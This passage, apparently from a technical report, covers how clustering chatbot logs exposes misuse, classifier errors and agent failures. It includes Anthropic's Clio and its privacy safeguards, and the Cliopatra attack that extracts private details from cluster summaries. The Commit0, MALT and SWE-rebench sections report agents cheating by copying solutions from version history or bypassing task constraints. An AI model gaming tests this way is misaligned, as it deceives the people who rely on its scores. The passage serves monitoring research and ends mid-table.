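Tamkin and colleagues describe two other cases from 2024. In one, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single conversation of this kind, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. In the other, heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude without permission.

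In each case, authorised staff examined the suspicious cluster before Anthropic removed any accounts. This step matters in cases like the reselling one because heavy use could also come from a busy office. An investigator has to establish who is using the accounts, and on what terms, to determine whether the use is a violation.

Tamkin and colleagues argue that simpler tools would have missed some of this abuse because several attempts used formats that would evade string matching. This is plausible for requests that were worded differently, since their summaries can still be similar. It is less obvious for the role-play accounts, which shared an identical prompt structure that software looking for repeated text might well have found. The paper reports no test of string matching on these cases.

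Anthropic also used Clio when it didn't yet know what misuse would look like. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. It ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude operated a desktop, then used the results to refine its safety measures and act against some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues don't describe the harms they found, so outsiders can't judge whether a list of risks written in advance would have covered them.

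### Comparing two harm scores

Clusters can also show where a safety classifier goes wrong. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 random Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in the autumn of 2024 and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. They then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. A high score with few flags suggests that the classifiers are missing harmful conversations (false negatives), while a low score with many flags suggests that they are flagging harmless ones (false positives).

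| Conversations | What the classifiers did | Suspected error |
|---|---|---|
| Help with CVs and job applications | Often flagged them | False positives |
| Programming questions related to security or networks | Flagged several clusters | False positives |
| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures | Often flagged them | False positives |
| Choosing profile pictures and headshots | Flagged them too often | False positives |
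| Translations of sexually explicit text | Often missed them | False negatives |
| "Uncensored" novels with extreme sex and violence | Flagged 60% | False negatives |
| Unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes | Flagged 31% | False negatives |

This is probably the most useful thing an overlay did in any of the three systems, because it gave engineers specific groups of errors to fix. For example, Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the classifiers flag CVs because CVs, like many attempts to track someone, contain a lot of personal details. An engineer could add ordinary CVs to the harmless text that the classifier learns from. If she read the false alarms one at a time, she might not notice how many were CVs.

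Across clusters, the two measures had a Pearson correlation of 0.71. This statistic is 1 when two quantities rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The square of 0.71 is about 0.5, so one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

A correlation between clusters is weak evidence of how accurately the classifier labels single conversations. Suppose three clusters of 100 conversations contain 10, 30 and 50 harmful ones, and the classifier flags 10, 30 and 50 conversations in them respectively. The correlation is 1, even if every conversation it flagged is harmless. A correlation of 0.71 therefore doesn't mean that the classifier catches 71% of harmful conversations.

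Tamkin and colleagues assume the concern score is right when the two measures disagree. They base this on their hand check of 200 conversations, but only half of those were random, and the safety tools had already flagged the rest. If one in a hundred random conversations were harmful and unflagged, the check would have included about one. It therefore offers little evidence about harmful conversations that the classifiers miss, which the concern score is supposed to reveal.

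Some disagreements between the two measures may also arise because they measure different things. The concern score reflects how harmful a conversation seems from a safety perspective, while the classifiers check for breaches of Anthropic's rules. For example, a request for an election leaflet could break the rules on campaigning without being very alarming.

The low flag rates in the table also need careful interpretation. Some of the 69% of role-play conversations that the classifiers didn't flag may have been harmless, and Claude may have refused the harmful requests in others. Tamkin and colleagues note that a missed flag doesn't mean the user obtained harmful content, and that Anthropic ran other classifiers that weren't part of this analysis.

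Tamkin and colleagues left clusters with average concern scores below 1.75 out of their published chart to keep it readable. A cluster in which a tenth of the conversations score 5 and the rest score 1 averages 1.4, so it would not have appeared. Someone looking for misuse should also sort clusters by the number of conversations that score 4 or 5.

### The WildVis cases came from search

Deng and colleagues used keyword searches and IP address filters, not WildVis's map, to locate the misuse cases they report, the journalist and the immigration firm. They also retrieved a conversation from a study of personal disclosures by searching for a phrase from that study, which is much easier than discovering an unknown conversation. The immigration firm was a new find, but its conversations were connected by a shared IP address, which is unrelated to their position on a map.

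The map would have been a poor tool for finding these cases anyway. It shows only 1,500 of WildChat's roughly one million conversations, so unless the analyst already knew what to search for, the chance that it would include at least one of the journalist's 15 is about 2%.

Deng and colleagues used the map to compare subjects instead. They found a group of image-generator prompts in WildChat and a group of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They also displayed one user's whole history, which fell into two areas, coding and email writing. An investigator could do the same with a suspicious account, though she would need another way to find the account first. If most of its conversations were about writing bank notices and a few were about buying web addresses, she would quickly see where to read next.

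### Threat reports since 2025

The companies' own reports on misuse give some evidence that clustering helps in practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) credits Clio, classifiers and hierarchical summarisation with helping the company to detect and investigate a series of cases. In hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. Anthropic doesn't separate the three methods' contributions, so Clio may have produced the first lead in some cases and only helped to investigate others.

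Clustering would suit some cases better than others. One operator used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts with assigned political views. Claude decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts. Few ordinary users would ask for such decisions repeatedly, so these requests could easily form their own cluster. In another case, people running a recruitment scam asked Claude to make their poorly written messages sound like a native speaker's. Many honest users ask for the same thing, so a cluster based on the request would probably be huge and mostly harmless. Someone would have to read the messages to notice the scam.

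Clustering is only one possible source of leads. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates misuse, lists detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and publicly available information as sources. Anthropic's study of cyber misuse included 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic says a combination of automated safeguards and investigations identified them, so the total doesn't show how many accounts clustering found.

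In these reports, "cluster" often means a group of linked people or accounts. Anthropic's 2026 report uses it for groups of suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses it for a set of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute. Neither use implies that an algorithm grouped similar conversations.

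Some of the evidence linking accounts is outside the logs. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* summarises a February 2026 report by OpenAI on several scams and influence campaigns. In one campaign, the main ChatGPT account generated a batch of comments, and six apparently unrelated accounts on X posted matching text. A map of ChatGPT conversations could show the comments being written, but not that those six accounts had posted them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that people running these operations may use different companies' models at different stages, so one company's traffic may contain only part of the work.

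The same reports show why investigators should read an account's other conversations. One user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. Later the same user submitted status reports describing a far larger programme, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. A harm score would probably flag the refused request, but the status reports were much more informative.

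OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) gives similar examples. Accounts in one influence operation asked ChatGPT for help extracting usernames, removing links and formatting worksheets. They also had it polish work reports that revealed how the operation tried to stay hidden. On a topic map, most of these requests would appear among ordinary office tasks.

Once investigators understand a case, they can often automate the search for similar ones. After finding a cybercrime operation, Anthropic (2025) built a classifier for that kind of activity. Such a classifier can check every new conversation, which leaves analysts more time to read clusters that nobody has explained yet.

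### Whether the picture itself helps

There is better evidence that grouping conversations helps find harmful ones than that drawing them on a map does. A table of clusters sorted by size could have revealed the coordinated accounts found with Clio just as well as a map could, and Tamkin and colleagues don't say which display staff were using when they noticed them. The comparison of concern scores with flags also used clusters, but its published chart is an ordinary scatter plot of the two scores and doesn't use the conversations' positions on a map.

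JailbreakHunter offers the most direct support for the map, because its experts chose what to read by looking at regions. Five of the nine said the map view helped them narrow down suspicious groups quickly, but they had no other display to compare it with. A map also lets an analyst draw her own boundary around a group, which could help when k-means has split one kind of misuse between two clusters, though a list of nearest neighbours would also cross cluster boundaries.

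A controlled trial could test whether mapping clusters of exchanges helps analysts find harmful ones. All the analysts would get the same log, containing a known set of phishing campaigns, and the same harm scores and reading time. One group would use a map of the clusters, another a sorted table of the same clusters, and a third only keyword search. The researchers would then count how many separate campaigns each group found and how many innocent accounts it flagged.

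No published study appears to have done this. Deng and colleagues compared WildVis's search with a simple program that reads through the whole dataset, but only on speed. The search took 0.47 seconds and the program took about 19 minutes. A trial that compared a map with random reading wouldn't settle the question either, because the map users would also have the clusters and the harm scores.

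## Finding wrong or failed responses

An engineer who runs a chatbot for a city's parking office wants to know where it gives wrong answers. Grouping the conversations by subject shows her what people ask about, which can reveal misuse such as phishing but not whether an answer was wrong. She also needs evidence of how each conversation turned out, such as a test result or a user's complaint.

### Why wrong answers don't stand out

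Changing one number in an answer can make it wrong but moves its embedding very little. Suppose a user asks how long he has to appeal against a fine, and the chatbot says 14 days when the right answer is 28. A crude embedding might have an entry for every word in the dictionary, set to 1 if the word occurs in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the right and wrong answers each have 20 different words and differ only in the number, they share 19 words, so their cosine similarity is 19/20, or 0.95. Another correct answer, worded differently, might share only 8 of its 20 words with the first correct answer, for a similarity of 0.40. Real embeddings would put the two correct answers much closer together, but they would still put the 14-day answer very close to the 28-day answer it differs from by one number.

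*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that use embeddings to check responses against their source documents. The detector wrongly flagged no correct answers when researchers made the false ones by swapping answers between questions. On HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote subtly false answers, it wrongly flagged every correct answer, while a language model acting as a judge wrongly flagged 7%. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) used pairs of true and false statements that differed in a single name, such as the capital of Germany. Its embedding-based score favoured the true statement only with some embedding models and settings.

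Some failures have recognisable text, such as refusals, error messages and responses stuck in a loop. To find the others, the engineer has to colour the map by a signal of whether each response succeeded.

### How outcome signals mislead

| Signal | A good response can look like a failure if | A bad response can look like a success if |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | The answer key is wrong | The model cheated |
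| Another model's grade | The grader misunderstood the task | The grader accepted a plausible error |
| User's correction | The user is mistaken | The user didn't notice the error |
| Repeated request | The user wants another version | The user gave up after one attempt |

A model can pass a test without doing the task, although tests seem the most objective of these. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, found this in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. Some agents copied the original code from the project's version history. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) includes 103 transcripts in which models tried to bypass or ignore a task's constraints without being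 prompted to.

A benchmark's labels can also be at fault. Dar analysed four agents that had judged whether 2,737 warnings from code-scanning software pointed to real vulnerabilities. All four were marked wrong on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors were independent. Nearly half of the 574 came from a single project. The benchmark labelled 5% of that project's warnings as real, but the agents judged 58% to be real, and the code they cited did look exploitable. Dar suspects that the labels are wrong or that the labelling rule counts older vulnerabilities as false alarms.

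A grading model may miss an exploit that nobody has described to it. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking up the solution in a project's history, Claude labelled this a routine step. It flagged the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues checked a grader's flags by hand in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of AI agents. Depending on the benchmark, 87% to 100% of the flags they checked were right. They didn't measure how many failures the grader had missed, because that would have meant reading many long, unflagged transcripts.

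Users' corrections are also unreliable because some errors are easier to notice than others. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's programming answers and 10% of its legal answers are wrong. If programmers complain about half of the errors, because the code crashes, and people with legal questions complain about a tenth, because they are less likely to find out, the recorded failure rates are 5% and 1%. An engineer using a map coloured by complaints would focus on the programming cluster, although the legal answers are wrong just as often.

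### Failure rates and chance

In the engineer's log, 3% of conversations count as failures. She divides the log into 1,000 clusters and calculates each one's failure rate. In a cluster about appeal deadlines, 40 of 500 conversations failed, or 8%. In a cluster about disabled parking permits, 3 of 20 failed, or 15%. The permit cluster has the higher rate but is much weaker evidence of a problem, because it contains so few conversations.

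If a cluster of n conversations were no different from the rest of the log, each conversation would fail with probability p = 0.03. The probability of at least x failures would be

P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from x to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j conversations out of n. For the permit cluster, the probabilities of zero, one and two failures are 0.544, 0.336 and 0.099, which leaves 0.021 for three or more. For the appeals cluster, she would expect 15 failures, and the probability of 40 or more is about 3 in 100 million.

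The engineer is looking at 1,000 clusters. If each had 20 conversations and nothing wrong with it, a 2% chance of three or more failures per cluster would still produce about 21 clusters with that many. If she sorts by failure rate, she'll read those 21 first.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 0.05 limit by the number of clusters, giving 0.00005. A cluster of 20 would need 6 failures to count as significant, and a cluster of 500 would need 33. The appeals cluster easily qualifies. This rule makes even one false finding unlikely, but it misses many real problems in small clusters.

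The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the average share of false findings among the clusters she keeps. She sorts the probabilities, known as p-values, from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than k × q / m, where m is the number of clusters and q is the share of false findings she will tolerate. She keeps every cluster up to that rank. With q at 10% and 1,000 clusters, the permit cluster could pass only if about 210 clusters had p-values as small as its own.

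All of this assumes that conversations fail independently. If one user sent the same question 40 times, the appeals cluster contains one failure repeated 40 times. The engineer should count users or distinct prompts as well as conversations.

The 3% must also come from the same sample as the clusters. *Monitoring LLM Safety with BERTopic* (Prakash, 2026) shows flag rates by cluster for 500 examples, chosen to include equal numbers of harmless, toxic and jailbreak conversations. About two thirds of that sample is problematic by design, so a cluster with half its conversations flagged would have a lower flag rate than average.

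### Checking a pattern on new data

Picking the clusters with the highest failure rates also exaggerates how bad they are, because chance partly determines which clusters rank highest. Choosing the clusters on one part of the data and measuring their failure rates on another avoids this bias.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested this in *Measurement Under Selection* with a procedure called JANUS. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions that required it to find a code in linked tables, and it got 58 wrong. The error rate was 65% on questions that needed three lookups to get from a project to its code, and 7.5% on those that needed only one. This gap was 67 percentage points in the half of the data used to select patterns and 48 in the other half, which is still large.

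To see how big a gap can arise by chance, JANUS takes a property such as "needs three lookups" and creates decoys by shuffling its yes/no labels among the questions. It then estimates what share of the selected properties are flukes. If 4 of 200 decoys exceed a threshold, we would expect about 0.2 of 10 real properties to exceed it by luck. If 6 of the 10 actually exceed it, the estimated share of flukes is 0.2/6, or about 3%.

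The decoys had no clear advantage. Benjamini–Hochberg with q at 10% matched JANUS, selecting the same six patterns in the table task and none in two public benchmarks. In simulations that matched one of the benchmarks but had no real patterns, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of runs, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same check on new data.

More worryingly, JANUS can miss real patterns in small audits. The three audits had 115 to 160 examples each. In simulations of that size, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point difference in error rates less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 points or more for JANUS to confirm it in about 80% of runs. A small audit that finds no bad clusters is therefore very weak evidence that there aren't any.

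### Reading failures beside successes

A high failure rate shows the engineer which conversations to read, but not what went wrong. She reads 20 failed conversations from the appeals cluster alongside 20 successful ones. In 16 of the failures and 3 of the successes, the user mentions that the fine came by post. The deadline for those fines runs from the day of delivery, but the chatbot has been counting from the day of the offence. She can now correct the chatbot's instructions and check whether the failure rate falls.

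If she had read only the failures, she might have blamed something that is equally common in successes. Kapoor and colleagues had a model check 1,634 agent transcripts for several kinds of trouble and compared the failed runs with the successful ones:

| Benchmark and type of trouble | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| SciCode: error when using a tool | 98% | 100% |
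| CORE-Bench: broke an instruction | 63% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench: obstacle in the environment | 40% | 11% |
| AssistantBench: obstacle in the environment | 56% | 2% |

Nearly all failed SciCode runs had a tool error, but so did every successful run. Someone reading only the failures would miss this and might spend weeks fixing the tools. The AssistantBench figures are less impressive than they look because the grader could report an obstacle only if the agent had given no final answer, which almost excluded successful runs by definition.

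Dar similarly compared accuracy by subject, leaving out the project with the doubtful labels. The agents' answers were correct about 24% of the time in a cluster about web front-end security, and 88% of the time in the most accurate cluster. Removing the three largest code changes from each cluster changed its accuracy by at most two percentage points, so a few unusual cases didn't cause the differences. In the front-end cluster, the agents answered "vulnerable" 88% of the time, but few of these warnings were correct.

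This probably overstates the effect of subject. Dar clustered the steps in which the agents gave their verdicts, which include their reasoning, so conversations could end up in the same cluster partly because the agents had reached the same conclusion. Since most of the warnings were false alarms, any cluster full of "vulnerable" verdicts would have low accuracy. Clustering the warnings themselves would avoid this.

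### What production monitoring tools offer

Several commercial products automatically calculate the failure rate of each cluster. Datadog's *Patterns* describes a feature that analyses up to 10,000 spans (single operations, such as one call to a model) or 5,000 whole traces. A language model summarises them, and the software groups the summaries into topics with UMAP and HDBSCAN. A table lists each topic's size, error rate, cost, typical delay and evaluation results. Items that fit no topic go into an "Outliers" group.

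The feature also plots each topic as a bubble, with the number of interactions on one axis and a metric such as total errors on the other. Positions on this chart have a definite meaning, unlike those on a UMAP map, so the chart is better for choosing which failures to investigate.

To diagnose failures, Datadog suggests filtering for interactions that failed an evaluation and clustering only those. This fits more failures within the sampling limit, since at a 3% failure rate a random sample of 10,000 interactions would include only about 300 failures. But the engineer can't calculate each topic's failure rate from failures alone. She would need a second, unfiltered run to learn whether a topic fails unusually often or is just popular.

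Datadog's *Trace Cluster Map* documents an older style of view that clusters inputs and outputs separately and colours them by an evaluation or by response time. Datadog warns that distances on its scatter plot may be misleading and also offers a layout that packs each cluster into its own area.

PostHog runs its clustering jobs daily and reports the average cost, delay and error rate for each cluster. When it clusters evaluation results, it uses the grader's reasoning as well as the verdict and reports a pass rate. Including the reasoning could group failures that share a cause but differ in subject, if the grader identified the cause. A job needs only ten items to run, so some clusters will be tiny. With a 3% failure rate, 26% of clusters of ten would contain at least one failure by chance, and each of those would show a failure rate of at least 10%.

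An engineer using any of these tools should check what its error rate counts. If it counts only technical faults, such as requests that timed out, a fluent answer that gives the wrong deadline won't affect it.

### Comparing many responses to one prompt

Once the engineer has found a suspicious cluster, she can send one of its prompts to the model 50 times and compare the responses. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface for this. It shows the full responses in a grid and can highlight long phrases they share or words distinctive to each.

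Its most novel feature, positional diction clustering, groups matching sentences from different responses. The software puts every sentence in its own group, then works through pairs, starting with those that share the most words. It merges a pair's groups if the two sentences are similar enough and occur at about the same point in their responses, and if at least 70% of the sentences in the merged group would come from different responses. The interface can colour each group in the grid or list its sentences under one another, with repeated words in grey.

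If 46 responses give the deadline as 28 days and 4 give it as 14, the 4 should be easy to spot in such a list. Disagreement like this shows that the model is unreliable on a question. But all 50 responses could agree on 14 and still be wrong, and then none would stand out.

Gero and colleagues tested the interface with 24 graduate students against a plain list that users could group and collapse. In one task, students chose and edited one of nine versions of an email, and the new interface made no significant difference to their success or speed. In the other, they looked for differences between 25 responses from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. They found significantly more differences with the new interface and strongly preferred it. They also spent longer using it, 9.7 minutes against 8.8, which may explain some of the improvement.

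The students were looking for differences of any kind, including tone and structure, so the study doesn't show that people find more errors this way. Eight case studies were closer to real use. One participant, who was examining responses about the industrial revolution, found that a small model repeated whole sentences, and used the unhighlighted text to pick out unusual responses. Another participant, a lawyer working on trademark confusion, found sentences hard to judge outside their original context.

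Later tools have extended the comparison from responses to models. *BehaviorBox* (2025) searches for kinds of text on which one model performs better than another. It compares models because it is often difficult to decide whether generated text is "incorrect", and easier to define a difference in performance.

### Finding failures in agent transcripts

An agent's transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so reading even 20 failed runs is a lot of work. Docent, a tool that the nonprofit lab Transluce introduced in March 2025, has a language model read the transcripts first. In the workflow described in Transluce's *Search and clustering*, a user filters for failed runs and writes a rubric, such as "problems with the agent's environment". The model searches each run for matches, and Docent clusters them.

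Transluce no longer recommends this as the main way to use Docent. In the replacement, described in Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), a coding agent writes a plan of database queries and reading steps. A person can inspect the plan before the expensive reading begins, and the reading model has to cite the passages that support its claims. In a demonstration, the Docent team used a plan to search 200 successful runs on SWE-rebench, a programming benchmark, for cheating and found examples in about 15 minutes. Searching successful runs was important because a search limited to failed runs would have missed every agent that passed by cheating.

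Researchers have used Docent for several kinds of diagnosis:

- Transluce investigated why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points lower than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. As 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* recounts, the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one, and its instructions never mentioned a time limit.
- *BrowserArena* (2025) used it to group people's step-by-step comments on web agents. One group had 29 cases in which sites blocked the agent, including one where it failed the same kind of CAPTCHA five times.
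- *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) grouped the failures of phone-operating agents into 20 clusters for those using typed commands and 18 for those using the screen. Only 4.1% and 2.4% of failures were left over, but the method discarded groups of one, so a failure that happened once could not become a category.
- Kapoor and colleagues found that an agent for the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench had real test questions among its examples, and they dropped its results. They also found agents booking flights with the wrong payment card.

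Reading with a rubric works best when the engineer has some idea of what to look for. Hodoscope, Zhong and colleagues' tool, is meant for the stage before that, and it relies on a map. A language model describes each action in two short lines, leaving out details such as file names. The software embeds the descriptions, projects them with t-SNE and estimates how densely each group of runs fills each part of the map. The groups might be different models attempting the same benchmark. For group g at point p, the overlay shows

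Δ(p) = density of g at p − average density of the other groups at p

and colours positive values red. On Commit0, this drew attention to MiniMax-M2.5's trips through the version history. Comparing densities on a t-SNE map is normally risky, but here all the groups share one map, so distortion at a given point should affect them similarly.

Zhong and colleagues also used the overlay to order actions for review, and counted how many a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating. It took between one and four actions on average in three tests, compared with 6, 29 and 91 in random order. The improvement was largest where cheating was rarest, at 1.1% of actions. These figures don't measure how many cases a reviewer would miss. They also come from within the group known to have the problem, which someone starting from scratch would first have to identify.

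The method needs something to compare with, so it can't reveal cheating that every model does equally often. A single run that cheats may also not form a visible cluster. The parking engineer could compare this month's conversations with last month's, or an old version of the chatbot with a new one, but neither comparison would reveal an error that has been there from the start.

Clustering can also expose failures that no outcome label records. Dar lists five from production use. In one, a search tool mishandled certain patterns and returned no matches when there were some. The agents tried something else and often finished the task, so each run looked fine. Only a large cluster of empty searches made the fault visible. In another, many unrelated runs failed to log in to the same service because somebody had revoked a credential. These are anecdotes from the tool's own users, but the faults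 suit clustering because each produces nearly the same text every time.

A timeline may be more useful than a map for reviewing a single long run. *Transect* (2026) shows what an agent was doing at each turn alongside recorded events and token use, so a reviewer can go straight to the point where the agent got stuck.

### Grouping inputs by which models fail on them

All the methods so far group by text and then look at outcomes, whereas *FailureScope* (2026) uses outcomes to form the groups. It places two test tasks close together mainly if the same models fail on both, and gives a small weight to their wording. A tax question and a chemistry question could share a cluster because both require a kind of calculation that the same models get wrong.

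The method produced 25 clusters and left out 3.0% of the tasks. A test with shuffled results showed that the structure was stronger than chance would produce. But the silhouette score, which is close to 1 for well-separated clusters, was only 0.119, so many tasks could plausibly belong to more than one cluster. The method also needs several models' results on the same tasks, which an ordinary chat log doesn't contain.

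The number of failure clusters is hard to interpret because more failures tend to form more clusters, even when they are no more varied. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searched automatically for questions that models get wrong and found that models with higher error rates had more clusters of failures, with a correlation of 0.864. It treats this as evidence that weaker models fail in more varied ways. This may be true, but the correlation could also arise because those models had more failures to cluster.

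A person's judgement can improve the groups without much labelling. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied errors in detecting toxic comments, where a group might be comments about one demographic. A person labels whether selected errors belong to the group, mainly those the software classifies with least confidence, and the software uses these labels to sort the rest. For several groups, it reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels. The parking engineer could use the same approach to find other answers that miscount the deadline for posted fines, including some outside the appeals cluster. She would still need to find the first few herself, because the software in this study learned to recognise groups people had already defined.

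## Inspecting traffic without reading private conversations

The phishing investigator couldn't tell from the suspicious cluster's title how much the classifier had missed, so she read some of the conversations. People write to chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and some of the conversations about bank notices may contain a real customer's account details. She has to open conversations to confirm a problem, but her company's privacy rules may forbid it.

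Anthropic runs Clio in two ways. In research runs, analysts see only descriptions of groups of conversations. In safety runs, a few staff can trace a group back to the conversations and accounts in it.

### Clio's four protections

Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Research runs protect it in four steps:

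1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private details.
2. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The model that names and describes each cluster also has instructions to leave out private details.
4. Another model, the auditor, reads the finished descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

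The second step is needed because a summary without names can still describe only one person, such as a lighthouse keeper asking about divorce. Clio counts accounts as well as conversations because one person might have 200 conversations about the same lawsuit.

To test these steps, Tamkin and colleagues had the auditor grade text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and treated 3 and above as acceptable. A request for a jingle that names the user's start-up gets a 2. An email inviting relatives to Springfield, Ohio, gets a 3 because it fits thousands of people. In a 2024 sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Nearly all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

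The last figure matters most, because analysts in research runs see only the cluster descriptions, but it is also the least certain. If the clusters averaged 100 conversations, the sample would have produced only 50 clusters, and finding no bad descriptions among 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

The result also depends on the auditor's judgement. The auditor was right 98% of the time on a test set of 1,237 descriptions, about half of which had invented private details added. These included names, addresses and financial information, which are probably easier to recognise than a combination of ordinary facts that fits only one person.

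### What safety investigators may see

Some of these protections would hide misuse. With a ten-account minimum, for example, Clio would discard a cluster containing only conversations from the nine linked accounts in the phishing example. Anthropic therefore drops the minimum sizes and the auditor in safety runs.

| | Research run | Safety run |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cluster size | Yes | No |
| Auditor removes clusters | Yes | No |
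| Results lead back to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who sees the results | Analysts, and sometimes the public | A small number of authorised staff |
| Who can open conversations | Nobody using the results | Authorised staff |

Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes a separate version of Clio for safety work. The raw conversations stay in a restricted environment, where designated members of the Trust and Safety team can review those from a suspicious cluster. Clio's interface can also open representative conversations from a cluster, but Anthropic limits this feature to staff with an authorised need unless the data are public or synthetic.

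Privacy in a safety run therefore depends mainly on who has access, and outsiders have to trust Anthropic to enforce its rules. Safety runs include some traffic from other companies' software, but the rules exclude certain accounts, such as those of trusted organisations whose agreements forbid Anthropic to retain their data. Clio would not find a misuse campaign run through one of those accounts.

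### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study its traffic through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. The groups were Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied conversations from Claude.ai, and METR studied those from Claude Code.

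The groups wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the software sorted the answers into categories. The groups received only the categories and the number of conversations in each. Anthropic could review the findings for privacy, confidential business information, material that would help people break its rules, and accuracy, but it had no other say over what the groups published.

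The results can show where errors would do the most damage. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people handed over work that affects others or is hard to undo. This was most common when people wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. The categories don't show whether Claude's guidance was right.

### Questions nobody could check

A badly worded question can produce categories that misrepresent the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of asking about each user's attitude to running. Claude will report an attitude even where there is none, and might infer that someone who wants book recommendations prefers to sit still.

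This is especially misleading in a search for problems. Suppose 2% of 250,000 conversations contain a wrong answer, and a researcher has Claude answer "What did the assistant do wrong?" for each conversation. Claude names a fault in every one, so all the clusters describe faults. If she adds "nothing" as an option, Claude might find 90% of the 5,000 real errors but also name a fault in 5% of the other 245,000 conversations. It would then report 4,500 real errors and 12,250 false ones, so the apparent error rate would be 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the reported errors would be false. Someone who could read 20 of the conversations would soon notice the problem, but the outside groups couldn't read any.

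Clio tends to give clusters names that describe harm, which helps a safety team but can exaggerate minor faults. According to Anthropic, ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". Clio's published accuracy figures don't show whether such labels are right, because the human reviewers checked how well Clio identified topics, not how well it judged Claude's behaviour or users' feelings.

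Anthropic's researchers rewrite their questions repeatedly over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. This would catch a question that forces Claude to invent a fault. But these tests can't show how a question will perform on kinds of work that are rare in WildChat, which is why some questions still failed on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording was flawed.

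METR's study relied on Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take people without AI. To check these estimates without opening any conversations, METR compared them with known times from an earlier study of software developers and found that the two were correlated. Researchers could check answers to other questions in a similar way if they had a separate set of conversations with known answers.

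Anthropic recommends estimating prevalence with classifiers that have fixed categories, and using the open-ended clusters only to understand what each category contains. Cluster sizes depend partly on chance, and about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics but count towards only one cluster. Anthropic also merged some clusters that were too small to release, so a rare kind of misuse could end up in a cluster about something else.

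### Which misuse Anthropic withheld

Anthropic released most of the clusters that described misuse. It altered or removed those that described how users got around its safeguards, rather than what they were trying to do, and gave the researchers a brief reason each time.

| Study | Clusters altered or removed | Conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford (without the withheld question) | 3.33% | 3.85% |
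| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These shares are small, but the missing clusters are the ones that someone studying jailbreaks would most want. JailbreakHunter's experts needed the wording of the prompts to tell whether a method was new. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold working methods, but without them outsiders can use the released data to study what people attempt but not how they succeed.

### Whether the protections can withstand an attack

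Tamkin and colleagues measured how often private details leak by accident. *Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether someone could extract them on purpose. They attacked a local copy of Clio, using invented patients. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the target's disease by adding conversations to the data and reading the resulting cluster descriptions.

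Researchers mixed invented medical chats with 1,000 conversations from WildChat and attacked 100 of the invented ones in all. The attacker could decline to answer when unsure. The result depended heavily on which models ran the copy.

| Models running the copy | Chats for which the attacker named a disease | Correct answers among those |
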